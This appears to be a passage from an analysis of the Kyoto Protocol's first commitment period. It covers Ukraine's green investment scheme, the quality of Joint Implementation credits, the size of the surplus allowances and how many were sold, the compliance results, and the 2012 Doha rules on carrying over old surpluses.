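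Ukraine's choice of projects made this kind of substitution easy. Kushko said the government preferred small projects in schools, hospitals and similar institutions, all of which already depended on the state budget. She said the aim was to reduce practical risks, which was reasonable, since ministries knew these buildings and could bundle many similar repairs together. But in a deep recession, a government would be tempted to let the carbon money replace its own maintenance spending.

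Japan had already received its AAUs, so like Hungary's buyers it had little leverage. It could refuse to approve projects, but that would not recover the money it had already paid to Ukraine. After 2012 it had no Kyoto target to meet, so threatening to stop buying would put little pressure on Ukraine. The guideline called for settling disputes through "mutual consultations" and provided no court or arbitrator.

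### Staged payments and refunds

If NEDO had paid in stages, it could have held back money until Ukraine finished the work. For example, it could have paid a fifth of a €300 million contract at the start and the rest as projects were completed. Ukraine had completed €3.5 million of work by the end of 2011, so Japan would still have held almost all of the remaining €240 million. Ukraine would have had a strong reason to speed up and much less cash to divert.

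When payment comes in instalments, somebody has to fund the work before the next one arrives. Kushko reported that commercial loans for such projects were extremely hard to get in 2009, and a government short of money for pensions could hardly have lent it to a window programme. Ukraine would probably also have asked to deliver the AAUs in stages, leaving Japan unsure of meeting its target. Holding the money in euros in an account outside the Ukrainian budget, and releasing it to contractors with both sides' consent, would have avoided most of these problems. The cash would have been kept away from the Treasury and protected from devaluation. This arrangement would not have stopped Ukraine from cutting its own spending on schools, or made expensive projects cheaper.

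Repayment clauses offer less protection than they appear to. Ukraine's clause covered unused money, so a ministry near its deadline could avoid repayment by signing contracts quickly, even for poor projects. Recovering money that a contractor has already taken requires proof of misuse, which Ukraine's prosecutors rarely established.

A refund also does not cut emissions. Kyiv Post reported that even if Ukraine repaid the money, the buyer would keep 75 per cent of the AAUs. Japan could then have used those allowances for free, with no emission cuts in return. A buyer that cares about the cuts will prefer to extend the deadline, as Japan did repeatedly, and the seller knows this. A better clause would make the buyer cancel AAUs if the promised cuts were not made, but few governments would buy allowances on those terms if they needed every one to meet their target.

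## Joint Implementation: surplus allowances turned into project credits

Ukraine sold 47 million AAUs through its green investment scheme, but it issued more than ten times as many emission reduction units (ERUs), the credits from Joint Implementation projects. These projects cut emissions in one country with a Kyoto target, and a government or company in another used the credits to cover its own emissions. Every ERU was converted from one of the host country's AAUs, and Ukraine had a surplus of billions. ERUs still looked safer than AAUs because each came from a particular factory, mine or pipeline.

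### How an allowance became a credit

The owner of a project estimates the baseline, meaning the emissions that would occur without the project. The number of credits is the baseline minus the actual emissions. An auditor checks the figures, and the host country then converts the same number of AAUs into ERUs and transfers them. Because the host gives up one AAU for each ERU, the total number of units under the Protocol does not change.

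A credit is false if the project would have gone ahead without it, or if the project owner set the baseline too high (overcrediting). Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, give the example of a host country that holds 10,000 AAUs and would emit 12,000 tonnes without climate policy, so it has to cut 2,000 tonnes. If it issues 1,000 ERUs for projects that cut nothing, it has 9,000 AAUs left and has to cut 3,000 tonnes. The buyer emits 1,000 tonnes more and the host 1,000 tonnes less, so the false credits do not raise total emissions.

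Now suppose that the host would emit only 6,000 tonnes. Its remaining 9,000 AAUs are still more than enough, and it doesn't have to cut anything:

| | Host short of allowances | Host with a surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAUs at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Emissions without climate policy | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| AAUs left after issuing 1,000 ERUs | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Cuts the host must make if the ERUs are false | 3,000 | 0 |
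| Rise in total emissions if the ERUs are false | 0 | 1,000 |

The result in the right-hand column is the same as in the earlier two-state example, where the seller simply sold spare allowances.

A genuine project in a surplus country does not cause this harm. If it cuts emissions by 1,000 tonnes, the cut offsets the buyer's extra emissions, which amounts to a greening ratio of 1. The host's surplus stays at 4,000 AAUs because its allowances and its emissions both fall by 1,000. In theory, Joint Implementation was better than a green investment scheme because the cuts came before the credits.

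Some governments had much more reason than others to check whether the cuts were real. According to *Joint Implementation* (Shishlov, Bellassen and Leguet, 2012), France regarded false credits as a threat to its treasury, because it was unsure of meeting its target and might have had to replace the AAUs it gave up. Ukraine expected a large surplus and saw no significant economic risk. An official at the Ukrainian agency in charge told Kollmuss and colleagues that it "did not make a big issue of additionality". Germany, which had not expected a large surplus, approved 25 projects and rejected 45, then defended some of the rejections in court.

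### Why ERUs sold better than AAUs

Many governments had said they would not buy hot air, but most ERUs went to companies. Power stations and factories in the EU carbon market could use ERUs, but not AAUs, to cover their emissions. By April 2015 they had used more than 560 million ERUs, nearly two-thirds of those issued.

This demand made ERUs more valuable than AAUs. Shishlov and colleagues found a premium of up to 50 per cent. That fits the prices of 2010, when Hungary's ministry had buyers for AAUs at about €8 and ERUs at one point cost more than €12. A government could therefore raise the value of a spare allowance by up to half by attaching it to a project. *Critical Reflections on Joint Implementation Projects in Ukraine* (Zhenchuk, 2012), a study for the National Ecological Centre of Ukraine, describes this conversion as a way for the country to export excess AAUs that few buyers wanted.

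The quantities support this view. By August 2014 countries had transferred about 857 million ERUs, compared with about 450 million AAUs sold directly. But the state did not necessarily receive the premium, since the ERUs went to the project owners.

### Track 1

Under the procedure called Track 1, the host country wrote its own rules, decided whether a project was additional and issued the credits (ERUs). No international body reviewed its decisions. Under Track 2, a UN committee could review each project and each request for credits. Host countries issued 97 per cent of all ERUs under Track 1.

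To qualify for Track 1, a country needed, among other things, a working registry and an up-to-date emissions inventory. Negotiators had expected the former communist countries to have trouble with these requirements and rely on Track 2, but most countries, including Russia and Ukraine, qualified as early as 2008. The requirements tested whether a country could count its emissions and allowances, not whether it would lose anything by approving bad projects.

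Track 2 was not very strict, since the committee reviewed nine of 52 projects and rejected one. Still, nitric acid plants, which Kollmuss and colleagues rated highly, produced 54 per cent of Track 2 credits and only 3 per cent of Track 1 credits. Many project owners avoided Track 2 because it was slower and, until 2011, the only track with fees.

Most host countries, including Russia and Ukraine, relied on auditors that the UN committee had accredited for Track 2. The committee had no power over their Track 1 work, so it could not act when one developer complained about lax audits of Track 1 projects. National authorities could not withdraw the auditors' accreditation, and project owners chose and paid the auditors. One firm, Bureau Veritas, audited projects that earned 78 per cent of all ERUs. In the projects they sampled, Kollmuss and colleagues found the claims of additionality implausible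 in 77 per cent of those approved by Bureau Veritas and 12 per cent of those approved by other auditors. Part of the gap may reflect when and where the firm worked, since it gained much of its business late in the period.

### The rush of 2011–2012

By the end of January 2012, countries had issued 119 million ERUs. Shishlov and colleagues forecast a total of up to 356 million by April 2013. The total reached about 872 million by March 2015.

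Most of the increase came from projects that host governments approved in 2012, the last year of the first commitment period. These were almost half of all projects, and they earned 71 per cent of the ERUs. All of them claimed credits for earlier years. The rules allowed claims back to 2008 so that early projects would not lose credits while governments were setting up their procedures. This also let the owner of an old project apply for five years of credits at the end of the period. One Ukrainian project went from its first endorsement to its first credits in less than 40 days.

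Owners hurried to obtain credits even as the price of an ERU fell from more than €12 in 2010 to less than €0.10 in early 2013. They could still profit if they had already finished a project, because they only needed to pay for documents and audits, which cost around €50,000. At €0.20 per ERU, an owner would recover this with 250,000 credits, and many of the late projects received millions. A company that needed the revenue to build something new could not obtain credits for so little money. Zhenchuk argues that projects which did not depend on the credits drove out those that did and pushed prices down further.

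Ukrainian officials also allegedly used their power over approvals to make developers transfer ERUs through selected middlemen. Developers told Kollmuss and colleagues that towards the end of the period they could get their ERUs only this way, and that some middlemen kept up to half. Ukraine's registry recorded many transfers to a small number of accounts in 2012 and 2013, which fits the allegation but does not prove it.

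### The sample of 60 projects

The most thorough evaluation of these credits is a study by Kollmuss and colleagues, commissioned by the governments of Austria, Finland and Switzerland. Its random sample of 60 projects was drawn to represent host countries, tracks and project types in proportion to their expected credits, so the results describe the average credit better than the average project. Project documents were available for 54 of the 60.

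The researchers first compared each project's start date with the date of the owner's earliest visible effort to register it, such as obtaining the government's endorsement. They judged a gap of up to three years plausible, three to five years questionable and anything longer not plausible. A company that needed carbon revenue to justify an investment would be unlikely to wait five years before applying for it.

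They then checked the arguments in the project documents. Many owners claimed that, without credits, their project would return less than the minimum investors would demand. Only two of the 21 projects that relied on this comparison gave enough information for an outsider to repeat the calculation. The minimum return averaged 15.8 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for projects in developing countries under the Clean Development Mechanism. A Russian project with an expected return of 22.7 per cent passed because its owner had set the minimum at 25 per cent. Credits raised one Polish wind farm's return only from 5.87 to 5.94 per cent.

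If both the timing and the argument were questionable, the researchers rated the project as not plausible. The ratings came out as follows:

| Claim of additionality | Projects | Share of projects (per cent) | Share of ERUs (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Questionable | 16 | 27 | 12 |
| Not plausible | 26 | 43 | 73 |
| No documents | 6 | 10 | 1 |

The researchers acknowledge that these ratings are partly subjective and rest on public documents. A late application is also weaker evidence in Russia, which approved no projects until 2010, so they generally treated Russian claims as a warning sign only if they reached back more than four years. Projects with such claims still earned 62 per cent of the country's ERUs. For example, the largest project of all received 77 million ERUs for using gas that Russian oil fields would otherwise have burned off. The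 company decided to go ahead in 2003, before the Protocol was in force, and submitted the full project for audit in 2011.

The figure of 73 per cent depends heavily on fourteen big projects, all rated not plausible, which earned 68 per cent of the sample's ERUs. A different sample could have given a noticeably different figure. However, Kollmuss and colleagues also reviewed the six largest types of project, which account for 84 per cent of all ERUs. Types they rated low in quality produced 50 per cent of all ERUs, and types they rated questionable produced another 30 per cent. This review drew partly on the same sample, but it also used national statistics, interviews and the dates of many more projects.

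### Coal waste and nitric acid

The largest type consisted of 78 projects at coal waste piles in eastern Ukraine, which earned 219 million ERUs, about a quarter of the total. The piles contain some leftover coal and can catch fire by themselves. Most of the projects dug out the coal and burned it in power stations. Their owners claimed credits for preventing fires and for avoiding methane emissions and electricity use at mines, which would have to produce less coal.

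Digging coal out of waste piles was already profitable in Ukraine, according to local press reports. Of 16 projects that Kollmuss and colleagues examined more closely, most had started in 2008, but 15 received their first endorsement only in 2012. Owners often pointed to a similar project that had already passed, whose owner had pointed to another, instead of showing that their own project needed the credits. The researchers followed these references through as many as five projects, and the last could be several times the size of the first.

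The baselines were even less believable. Surveys had found that 78 per cent of the piles in one region and 83 per cent in another were burning or had burned at some time. Project documents used these figures as the share of coal in each pile that would have burned completely between 2008 and 2012. Kollmuss and colleagues calculated from the credits claimed that the projects would have had to extract about 24 million tonnes of coal a year, roughly 30 per cent of Ukraine's production. Industry experts told them that this much extraction would have transformed the country's coal industry.

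Ukraine's emissions inventory did not include fires in waste piles, so even a real reduction in these fires would not have lowered the country's reported emissions. Ukraine still gave up an AAU for every credit. A country short of allowances would have had to make equal cuts elsewhere to replace them, but Ukraine had a surplus and did not need to.

Nitric acid plants, which mainly supply fertiliser makers, are a much better case. They release nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas, and a catalyst can destroy most of it. The catalyst saves no money and produces nothing to sell, so unless the law requires one, credits are a plant's only financial reason to install it. The most common method was also cheap, at an average of €0.89 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The 41 registered projects earned about 5 per cent of all ERUs, and nitric acid was the only one of the six project types that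 Kollmuss and colleagues rated highly.

Even here, countries with a surplus were more generous. Most Western European governments set baselines of no more than 2.5 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid, based on EU standards for good practice. One German operator sued for a higher baseline and lost. Plants in Eastern Europe generally used their past emissions, which gave baselines of 4.3 to 13.5 kilograms. A plant that cut its emissions from 8 kilograms per tonne to 1 would earn credits for 1.5 kilograms per tonne with a baseline of 2.5, but for 7 with its past emissions as the baseline.

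A country's surplus did not alone determine the quality of its credits. Sweden used high baselines although it had no large surplus. Poland expected a large surplus, but 70 per cent of its ERUs came from nitric acid plants, and its rules excluded projects that owners had already carried out.

### Where the 600 million tonnes come from

Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that Joint Implementation may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. About 95 per cent of the 872 million ERUs came from countries that could have expected a significant surplus, which the researchers define as average emissions in 2003–2007 more than 20 per cent below the target. Roughly three-quarters of the credits were unlikely to be additional. With the sample's 73 per cent, the sum is:

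872 million × 0.95 × 0.73 ≈ 605 million

If the questionable credits were false as well, the result would be about 700 million. Overcrediting in projects that were otherwise additional would raise it further.

The estimate compares what happened with a scenario in which countries met their targets at home and nothing else changed. This is a strong assumption, because without ERUs, European companies could have bought more credits from developing countries, and those credits were also in oversupply. If the credits would otherwise have gone unsold and came from cuts that had already happened, total emissions would have been about the same with or without Joint Implementation. The estimate would be more accurate if the extra demand had led to new cuts in developing countries.

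The same share of the 560 million ERUs used in the EU market is about 400 million tonnes, the amount by which Kollmuss and colleagues think the credits may have undermined that market's target. But a company that handed in an ERU could save an EU allowance for later, so some of the extra emissions may have come years afterwards. Any saved allowances that the EU cancelled in the meantime would have led to no extra emissions.

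The calculation also assumes that the surplus countries would never have used the AAUs they converted. Otherwise, the conversion would only have brought later emissions forward. This assumption is fairly safe, because more than 91 per cent of ERUs came from countries that probably could not use their old surplus after 2012.

It is therefore more certain that countries issued around 600 million credits without a matching cut than that emissions rose by 600 million tonnes. The actual rise could well have been smaller, depending mostly on what European companies would have done without those credits.

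### What the mechanism achieved

Zhenchuk, although critical of the mechanism, lists Ukrainian projects that would probably not have happened without it, including some that captured methane from landfills and coal mines. They started when the rules were new and the risks high, and some stopped being viable when the credit price collapsed. Landfill gas and coal mine methane projects together produced 8.4 million ERUs, less than 2 per cent of Ukraine's total.

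The nitric acid projects had a more lasting effect. The EU market did not cover nitric acid plants in most countries until 2013, and Shishlov and colleagues argue that the projects helped identify ways to cut the plants' emissions and provided information for extending the market to cover them. The plants probably also made some cuts earlier than they would have otherwise.

Other benefits are harder to measure. A developer told Kollmuss and colleagues that the steel projects were not financially additional, but that the mechanism had brought climate change into the boardrooms of Russian and Ukrainian companies. The credits may also have sped up some energy-saving investments, but only if the owners knew about the credits when they decided to invest.

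Joint Implementation clearly made it cheaper to comply with Kyoto targets and the EU carbon market. But false credits from surplus countries lowered the cost only as hot air does, by letting buyers cover their emissions without a matching reduction elsewhere.

### Limits in the EU market

The EU capped the total number of Kyoto project credits that companies could use, which helped bring down the price. It also refused credits from forestry and other land use. Seven Ukrainian farming projects claimed to keep carbon in the soil by not ploughing. Ukraine got around the EU's ban by registering them as something other than land use, possibly to make their 20.7 million ERUs easier to sell in Europe.

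Later the EU banned credits for destroying HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a common refrigerant. The ban followed publicity about plants in developing countries that could earn more from destroying the gas than it cost to produce it. Two Russian projects had the same problem. In June 2011 their operators dropped the accounting rules that limited how much waste gas could earn credits, and the plants soon produced far more of it. Kollmuss and colleagues report an estimated 28 million to 33 million excess credits from these projects and a similar one. The projects were probably additional, since nobody would otherwise have paid to destroy all of the gas, but many of the credits did not represent real emission cuts.

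EU member states could not issue credits for cuts that EU law already required. If a project lowered emissions at plants in the EU carbon market, the member state also had to cancel an equal number of EU allowances so that the cut was not counted twice. These rules did not apply to Russia and Ukraine, which issued about 90 per cent of all ERUs.

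## The first period as a whole: what the surplus did to the cap

Countries with targets received 57.64 billion AAUs for 2008–2012 and emitted 46.72 billion tonnes, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2015). The difference was 10.92 billion, or 19 per cent of the total. Nearly all of it belonged to thirteen former communist countries:

| Billion tonnes, 2008–2012 | AAUs received | Emissions | Difference |
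| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 16.62 | 11.19 | 5.43 |
| Ukraine | 4.60 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| Eleven other former communist countries | 7.09 | 4.68 | 2.41 |
| EU-15 | 19.62 | 18.82 | 0.80 |
| Japan | 5.93 | 6.39 | −0.46 |
| Seven others | 3.78 | 3.64 | 0.14 |
| Total | 57.64 | 46.72 | 10.92 |

The Western countries and Japan also stayed within their combined limit, but only by 0.48 billion tonnes, or 1.6 per cent. Even this margin depended heavily on Article 3.7, a special rule that let some countries add deforestation to their base-year emissions. Australia added 132 million tonnes a year. At its target of 108 per cent, this gave it about 710 million extra AAUs over the period, more than the group's whole margin. Australia also had to account for its later deforestation, which the table leaves out.

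### Why the estimates differ

*Time to Get Rid of All That Hot Air* (ECO, December 2010), an article in the newsletter that environmental groups publish at the UN climate talks, put the surplus at 7 billion to 11 billion allowances. *Unveiling Assigned Amount Unit (AAU) Trades* (Aldrich and Koerner, 2012) found estimates of 8 billion to 13 billion in the literature. Six months later, *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (Point Carbon, 2012) put the surplus at 13.1 billion, which campaigners at Doha quoted as "over 13 billion".

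The 2010 estimate was a forecast made two years before the period ended, when nobody knew how fast emissions would recover from the recession. But the 11 billion and 13 billion figures differ mostly in what they include. Point Carbon started with 60.4 billion AAUs, including Canada's, and subtracted 49.4 billion tonnes of emissions. It then added 1.6 billion project credits that governments and European companies had bought, since each credit a country retired left it with one more spare AAU. This brought the surplus to 12.6 billion. Point Carbon also excluded Canada's shortfall of 0.5 billion because Canada had withdrawn from the Protocol, which raised the total to 13.1 billion.

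The final UN figures support this explanation. At the end of 2014, the national registries held 59.6 billion units of all kinds, including project credits and removal units for forests. Subtracting 0.35 billion cancelled units and the 46.72 billion tonnes of emissions leaves about 12.5 billion. The surplus was about 11 billion counting only national allowances, and 12 to 13 billion including the other units.

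Morel and Shishlov calculated the often quoted figure of 2.2 billion tonnes of hot air a year in 2014 as the fall in the former communist countries' emissions between their base years and 1997. Shishlov and colleagues also used it in their 2016 study of compliance. Over five years it comes to 11.1 billion tonnes, more than the 10.4 billion AAUs these countries actually had left, partly because it counts the whole fall from the base year, including the 5 to 8 per cent that most of the targets already required.

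The method also uses these countries' 1997 emissions to represent what they would have emitted later without climate policy. The resulting estimate is too high if their emissions would have grown after 1997, and too low if more old factories would have closed anyway.

A 2009 paper gives the surplus as 57.8 billion, which is almost certainly a misprint. That is more than all the AAUs countries received, so someone may have copied the total allocation by mistake.

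### How much countries sold

Sales are harder to count than the surplus. In September 2010 a UN Environment Programme database listed 33 trades totalling 470 million AAUs. Later that month its compilers removed three Ukrainian deals they had counted twice and two that Ukraine had cancelled, leaving 190 million, according to Aldrich and Koerner. The UN's log recorded transfers between countries, but not the account holders or any contracts for later delivery.

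In Europe, the log also mixed government sales with trading between companies. Whenever a company sold an EU emission allowance to a buyer in another member state, an AAU moved with it. Morel and Shishlov note that criminals who traded allowances to steal value added tax in 2008 and 2009 inflated these transfers further.

The best market data come from Point Carbon, which counted 56 deals for 314 million AAUs by mid-2012. The volumes and prices are estimates:

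| Year | AAUs sold (million) | Typical price (€) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | at least 29 | 14 for the first deals |
| 2009 | 140 | 10 |
| 2010 | under 57 | 7–10 |
| 2011 | 68 | 4–6 late in the year |
| 2012, to mid-year | 20 | 2–3, then under 2 |

At these volumes and prices, total revenue would have been a little under €3 billion. By the end of 2012 the price had fallen below €0.50, according to ECO's *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?*. Some sellers refused deals as the price fell, because they could no longer finance credible green projects and feared putting off European buyers.

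Point Carbon expected up to 70 million more AAUs to be sold before the accounts closed. The actual number seems to have been higher, since Kollmuss and colleagues counted about 450 million AAUs sold by August 2014. Those sales were about 4 per cent of the former communist countries' surplus. If project credits are included, about 12 per cent of the surplus left these countries.

Japanese companies were the largest group of buyers, with about 37 per cent of the volume up to mid-2012, followed by the governments of Japan and Spain. Japan was not part of the EU carbon market, so its registry is a useful check. At the end of 2014 it held 227 million more AAUs than Japan had originally received, equal to about half of all known sales, as well as 165 million project credits. Japan's emissions had exceeded its allocation by 464 million tonnes. The extra AAUs and credits covered most of that excess,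 and roughly 70 million tonnes remained to be covered by forest accounting or last-minute purchases.

Spain and Austria bought AAUs even though Point Carbon expected both to finish with a surplus on paper. Spain was heading for a shortfall of 100 million tonnes in sectors outside the EU carbon market, such as transport and farming. Its power stations and factories were likely to have 174 million spare EU allowances, but companies wanted to save these for later years, and the government could not use the AAUs that backed them. Austria had the same problem on a smaller scale, and in 2012 it bought 6 million AAUs from Bulgaria.

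Among the sellers, the Czech Republic accounted for a third of the volume, followed by Estonia and Ukraine.

Canada could have been the biggest buyer. Aldrich and Koerner projected that it would miss its target by about a billion tonnes, while Point Carbon later estimated 502.5 million. At the late-2011 price of about €6 a tonne, Canada could have covered the lower figure for around €3 billion, but it withdrew from the Protocol instead.

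### Compliance with and without hot air

All thirty-six countries that took full part in the first period complied. Twelve emitted more than their AAUs allowed, but forest accounting brought Italy, New Zealand and Slovenia back within their limits. *Final Kyoto analysis shows 100% compliance* (2016), a press release about the study by Shishlov and colleagues, lists the nine that still needed to buy units or share a joint target: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was only about 1 per cent of the emissions that the Protocol capped.

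Four of the nine, Austria, Denmark, Luxembourg and Spain, did not strictly need to buy anything. The EU-15 had a joint target, so each of the four would have counted as compliant as long as the fifteen countries together had enough units.

As a group, the 36 countries beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Shishlov and colleagues asked whether the group would still have complied if one favourable circumstance had been missing. They considered hot air, the absence of the United States and Canada, and the accounting rules for forests and land use. The group passed each time. But their figures also show what happens when two of these changes are combined:

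| Scenario | Margin below the target (billion tonnes a year) |
| --- | --- |
| Actual result | 2.4 |
| Without forest accounting | 2.0 |
| With the United States and Canada | 1.4 |
| Without hot air | 0.2 |
| Without hot air or forest accounting | −0.2 |
| Without hot air, with the United States and Canada | −0.8 |

The claim that the group would have complied without hot air is therefore correct, but it depends on counting forests or credits from developing countries. Those credits came to about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, enough to close the gap in the fifth row. Morel and Shishlov earlier found a gap of only 32 million tonnes without hot air or forest accounting. Most of the difference probably comes from Australia's extra AAUs for deforestation, which their calculation appears to include.

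The last row is more serious, because the available credits would not have covered it. The figure is based on the assumption that American and Canadian emissions would have been the same inside the Protocol as outside it. That is probably too pessimistic, since a binding target would have given both governments some reason to cut emissions.

### Two readings of the result

On the more favourable reading, the surplus did little damage because little of it was sold and the buyers' gaps were small. If each of the 450 million AAUs let a buyer emit a tonne it would otherwise have avoided, and the green investment schemes achieved nothing, the sales added 450 million tonnes, or about 1 per cent of the 46.72 billion that countries emitted. Including the estimated 600 million tonnes from project credits raises this rough upper limit to a little over 2 per cent. The real effect was probably smaller,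 because some buyers would have used other credits and some of the green projects worked.

The damage was small partly because the United States, the largest prospective buyer, had left the Protocol. According to Shishlov and colleagues, American and Canadian participation would have reduced the group's margin by a net 1 billion tonnes a year, or about 5 billion over the period. If the two countries had bought hot air to cover that amount, sales would have been more than ten times their actual level.

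Critics can reply that the unsold surplus still made the collective target meaningless. The limit for the 36 countries averaged 11.5 billion tonnes a year. Their emissions had already fallen to 9.7 billion tonnes in 1997, so they could have increased them by almost a fifth and still complied. They emitted an average of 9.3 billion tonnes a year, about 4 per cent less than in 1997.

Without hot air, the limit would also have been about 9.3 billion. To meet it, countries would have had to cut emissions by about 4 per cent from 1997 levels, a modest but real test, and they came very close to doing so. The recession makes this result hard to interpret. Emissions in the developed countries, including the United States and Canada, fell by 1.5 billion tonnes a year between 2007 and 2009, and some of that fall contributed to the result.

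The two readings are more compatible than they seem. Few countries needed to buy hot air because their own targets were easy to meet after the recession, so the small volume of sales suggests that the cap was loose. There is little doubt that the targets required almost nothing of the former communist countries. The remaining disagreement is about Western Europe and Japan, where compliance could have resulted from policy, luck or both.

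### Evidence of domestic effort

Michael Grubb, the editor of the journal that published the 2016 study, sees evidence in the first period that international legal commitments matter. EU and Japanese emissions in 2008–2012 were at least 20 per cent lower than central projections made after the Protocol's adoption. Compliance cost the EU less than 0.1 per cent of its GDP, and Japan even less. Many experts had expected it to cost four to ten times as much.

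The comparison with projections is useful, but forecasters in the late 1990s did not foresee the financial crisis that arrived in the first year of the period, so part of the 20 per cent reflects lower economic growth. The low cost could mean that governments found cheap ways to cut emissions, or that they had to make few cuts. Morel, Shishlov and Bellassen (2014), in *Domo arigato Kyoto*, are more cautious than Grubb and call the Protocol's direct effect on domestic cuts unclear. They give most of the credit to domestic policies, especially the EU carbon market. But the EU relied on that market to help meet its Kyoto target, so the market's effect is hard to separate from the Protocol's.

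The United States and Canada offer a rough comparison, since they had no working Kyoto target. Morel and Shishlov compared industry between 1990 and 2010:

| Change, 1990–2010 (per cent) | Western Kyoto countries and Japan | United States and Canada |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial output (value added) | +2.9 | +20.3 |
| Emissions per unit of output | −22.8 | −21.4 |
| Direct industrial emissions | −20.6 | −5.5 |

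Industrial emissions per unit of output fell at almost the same rate in both groups. The Kyoto countries cut their industrial emissions much further mainly because their output barely grew. This is evidence that the Protocol did not have a large effect on industry, although most climate policies began only after half of the twenty years had passed.

The evidence on energy supply is more favourable. Changes in the fuel mix explain about 45 per cent of the gap that opened between economic growth and emissions in the EU-15, and up to 80 per cent in Japan before the Fukushima nuclear accident, but very little in North America. In Western countries as a whole, however, the main change was from oil to gas, which can also happen because gas is cheap or convenient.

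Carbon dioxide emissions from the goods and services consumed in the Western Kyoto countries and Japan, including imports, rose by 5.9 per cent between 1990 and 2011. Some of the decline in domestic emissions therefore reflects production that moved abroad, though climate policy did not necessarily cause the move.

A better test would rerun the old projections with the growth rates and fuel prices that actually occurred, but without the climate policies adopted after 1997. If the projected emissions were well above the real ones, the difference would be a fair estimate of domestic effort. Researchers could then check that estimate against company data, for example by comparing factories in the EU carbon market with similar ones just below its size threshold. If the projected emissions were instead close to the real ones, the Western targets would also have contained hot air, which the much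 larger surplus in the East had hidden.

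## The Doha rules of 2012 and the fate of old surpluses

The first commitment period ended in December 2012 with more than 10 billion AAUs unused. Governments met in Doha that month to adopt targets for a second period, from 2013 to 2020, and had to decide whether countries could use the old allowances to meet them. The 1997 rules set no limit on this use, and the countries with the largest surpluses had little reason to accept one.

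### What was at stake

According to Kollmuss's *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (2013), a briefing for Carbon Market Watch, using the whole surplus would have let countries with new targets meet them without further cuts until well after 2020. Delay favoured countries that held surplus allowances, because unlimited carry-over would apply by default if there was no decision by the end of 2012, as Climate Action Network's *Carry over of surplus Kyoto Assigned Amount Units (AAUs)* (2012) pointed out.

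It was less clear that anyone would buy the units. Carbon Market Watch's *G-77 and China Proposal on the Carry-Over Rules of Kyoto Surplus Units* cites a Point Carbon estimate that demand was only 11.5 million tonnes, about a thousandth of the surplus. The European Union also argued at Doha that demand would be minimal before 2020.

But demand was low largely because the new targets were loose too. In the same briefing, Carbon Market Watch expected developed countries to build up 3.6 billion spare allowances by 2020, not counting the old ones. The old surplus would have mattered much more if governments had later tightened their targets, since a country could then have used saved AAUs in place of cuts. A country could also use its own surplus without finding a buyer.

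### The negotiating positions

Developing countries negotiated together as the G77 and China. Their proposal of September 2012 merged earlier ones from African countries, small island states and Brazil. The Africa Group (2011) had proposed limiting carry-over to 1 per cent of each country's first-period allocation. Under its proposal, countries could sell that amount if they spent half the revenue on cutting emissions at home, much as in a green investment scheme.

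The joint proposal replaced the limit on quantity with limits on use. A country could put all its unused AAUs into a reserve and draw on them only if its own emissions exceeded its new allocation. It could not sell them, and it would have to cancel any left at the end of the second period. It would also have to cancel new allowances above its emissions level in the last year of the first period. UNFCCC's *Analysis of quantitative implications of options for addressing the surplus and carry-over* (2012) estimated that this last rule would remove 5.8 billion to 7.3 billion new allowances over eight years, depending on how strict the targets were.

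Switzerland offered a compromise that again limited how many surplus allowances a country could keep. The UN climate secretariat modelled it with a ceiling of either 2.5 per cent of a country's first-period allocation or 150 million tonnes (UNFCCC 2012). At 2.5 per cent, Ukraine could have kept about 115 million AAUs, less than 5 per cent of its surplus.

The European Union had no common position for three years because Poland, which had a surplus of about 0.8 billion AAUs, strongly opposed any change to the carry-over rules. Some other new member states supported Poland to a lesser extent. Germany, the United Kingdom and Denmark wanted strict limits, even though Germany and the United Kingdom each had a surplus of about half a billion AAUs. The member states agreed only in the second week at Doha, and Kollmuss notes that the final decision closely resembled their internal compromise.

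Russia had refused a second-period target but objected to losing the use of its surplus. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus proposed sending the question to a technical body for another year of work. The countries had never agreed on voting rules, so decisions required consensus, and a determined objector could in principle block one.

The conference president, Abdullah bin Hamad al-Attiyah of Qatar, did not give Russia the chance to object. He pushed the main decisions through in two minutes, according to the Wuppertal Institute's *Doha*. He brought down his gavel before appearing to notice Russia's raised nameplate, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 November – 8 December 2012*. *Developing countries unhappy over low ambition in Doha outcomes* (Abdul Aziz and Raman, 2012) reported the Russian delegate's complaint that he had even banged the nameplate on the table, which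 he said was "not in line with the style of Russian diplomacy". Al-Attiyah replied that he would record the objection in the meeting's report.

The conference had restricted the surplus over the open objection of Russia and Ukraine, which together held well over half of it, though many delegates applauded and one can argue that consensus should not give a single country a veto.

### The rules for old allowances

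The decision appears in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013). A country with a new target could still carry over every unused AAU, but the units went into a separate account, the "previous period surplus reserve". The country could use them only at the end of the second period, and only for emissions above its new allocation, so it could not sell its new allowances and cover its own emissions with old ones.

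A country could also buy old AAUs from another country's reserve, up to 2 per cent of the buyer's own first-period allocation. There was no limit on how much a country could sell. If every country with a new target had bought as much as it could, together they would have bought about 700 million AAUs. Kollmuss estimated that 5 billion to 7 billion were available from such countries. Belarus and Kazakhstan had no first-period allocation, so on a literal reading of the rule they could not buy any.

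Countries without a new target could not trade units for the second period. This excluded Russia, Japan and New Zealand, which had declined new targets, and Canada, whose withdrawal from the Protocol took effect a week after the conference. Russia held the world's largest surplus and lost the only official market for it.

These rules were less strict than the G77's proposal because they allowed some trade in old AAUs and did not expressly require countries to cancel the rest in 2020. Kollmuss expected countries with leftover AAUs to ask for recognition of their "past efforts" in the next climate agreement.

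### Article 3.7ter

The restrictions on old AAUs would have achieved little if countries had received new surpluses through loose targets. Governments therefore added a paragraph to the treaty, Article 3.7ter, which limits each country's new allocation to its recent emissions:

allowances cancelled = new allocation − (average yearly emissions in 2008–2010 × 8)

If the result is negative, the country cancels nothing. The eight stands for the years in the second period.

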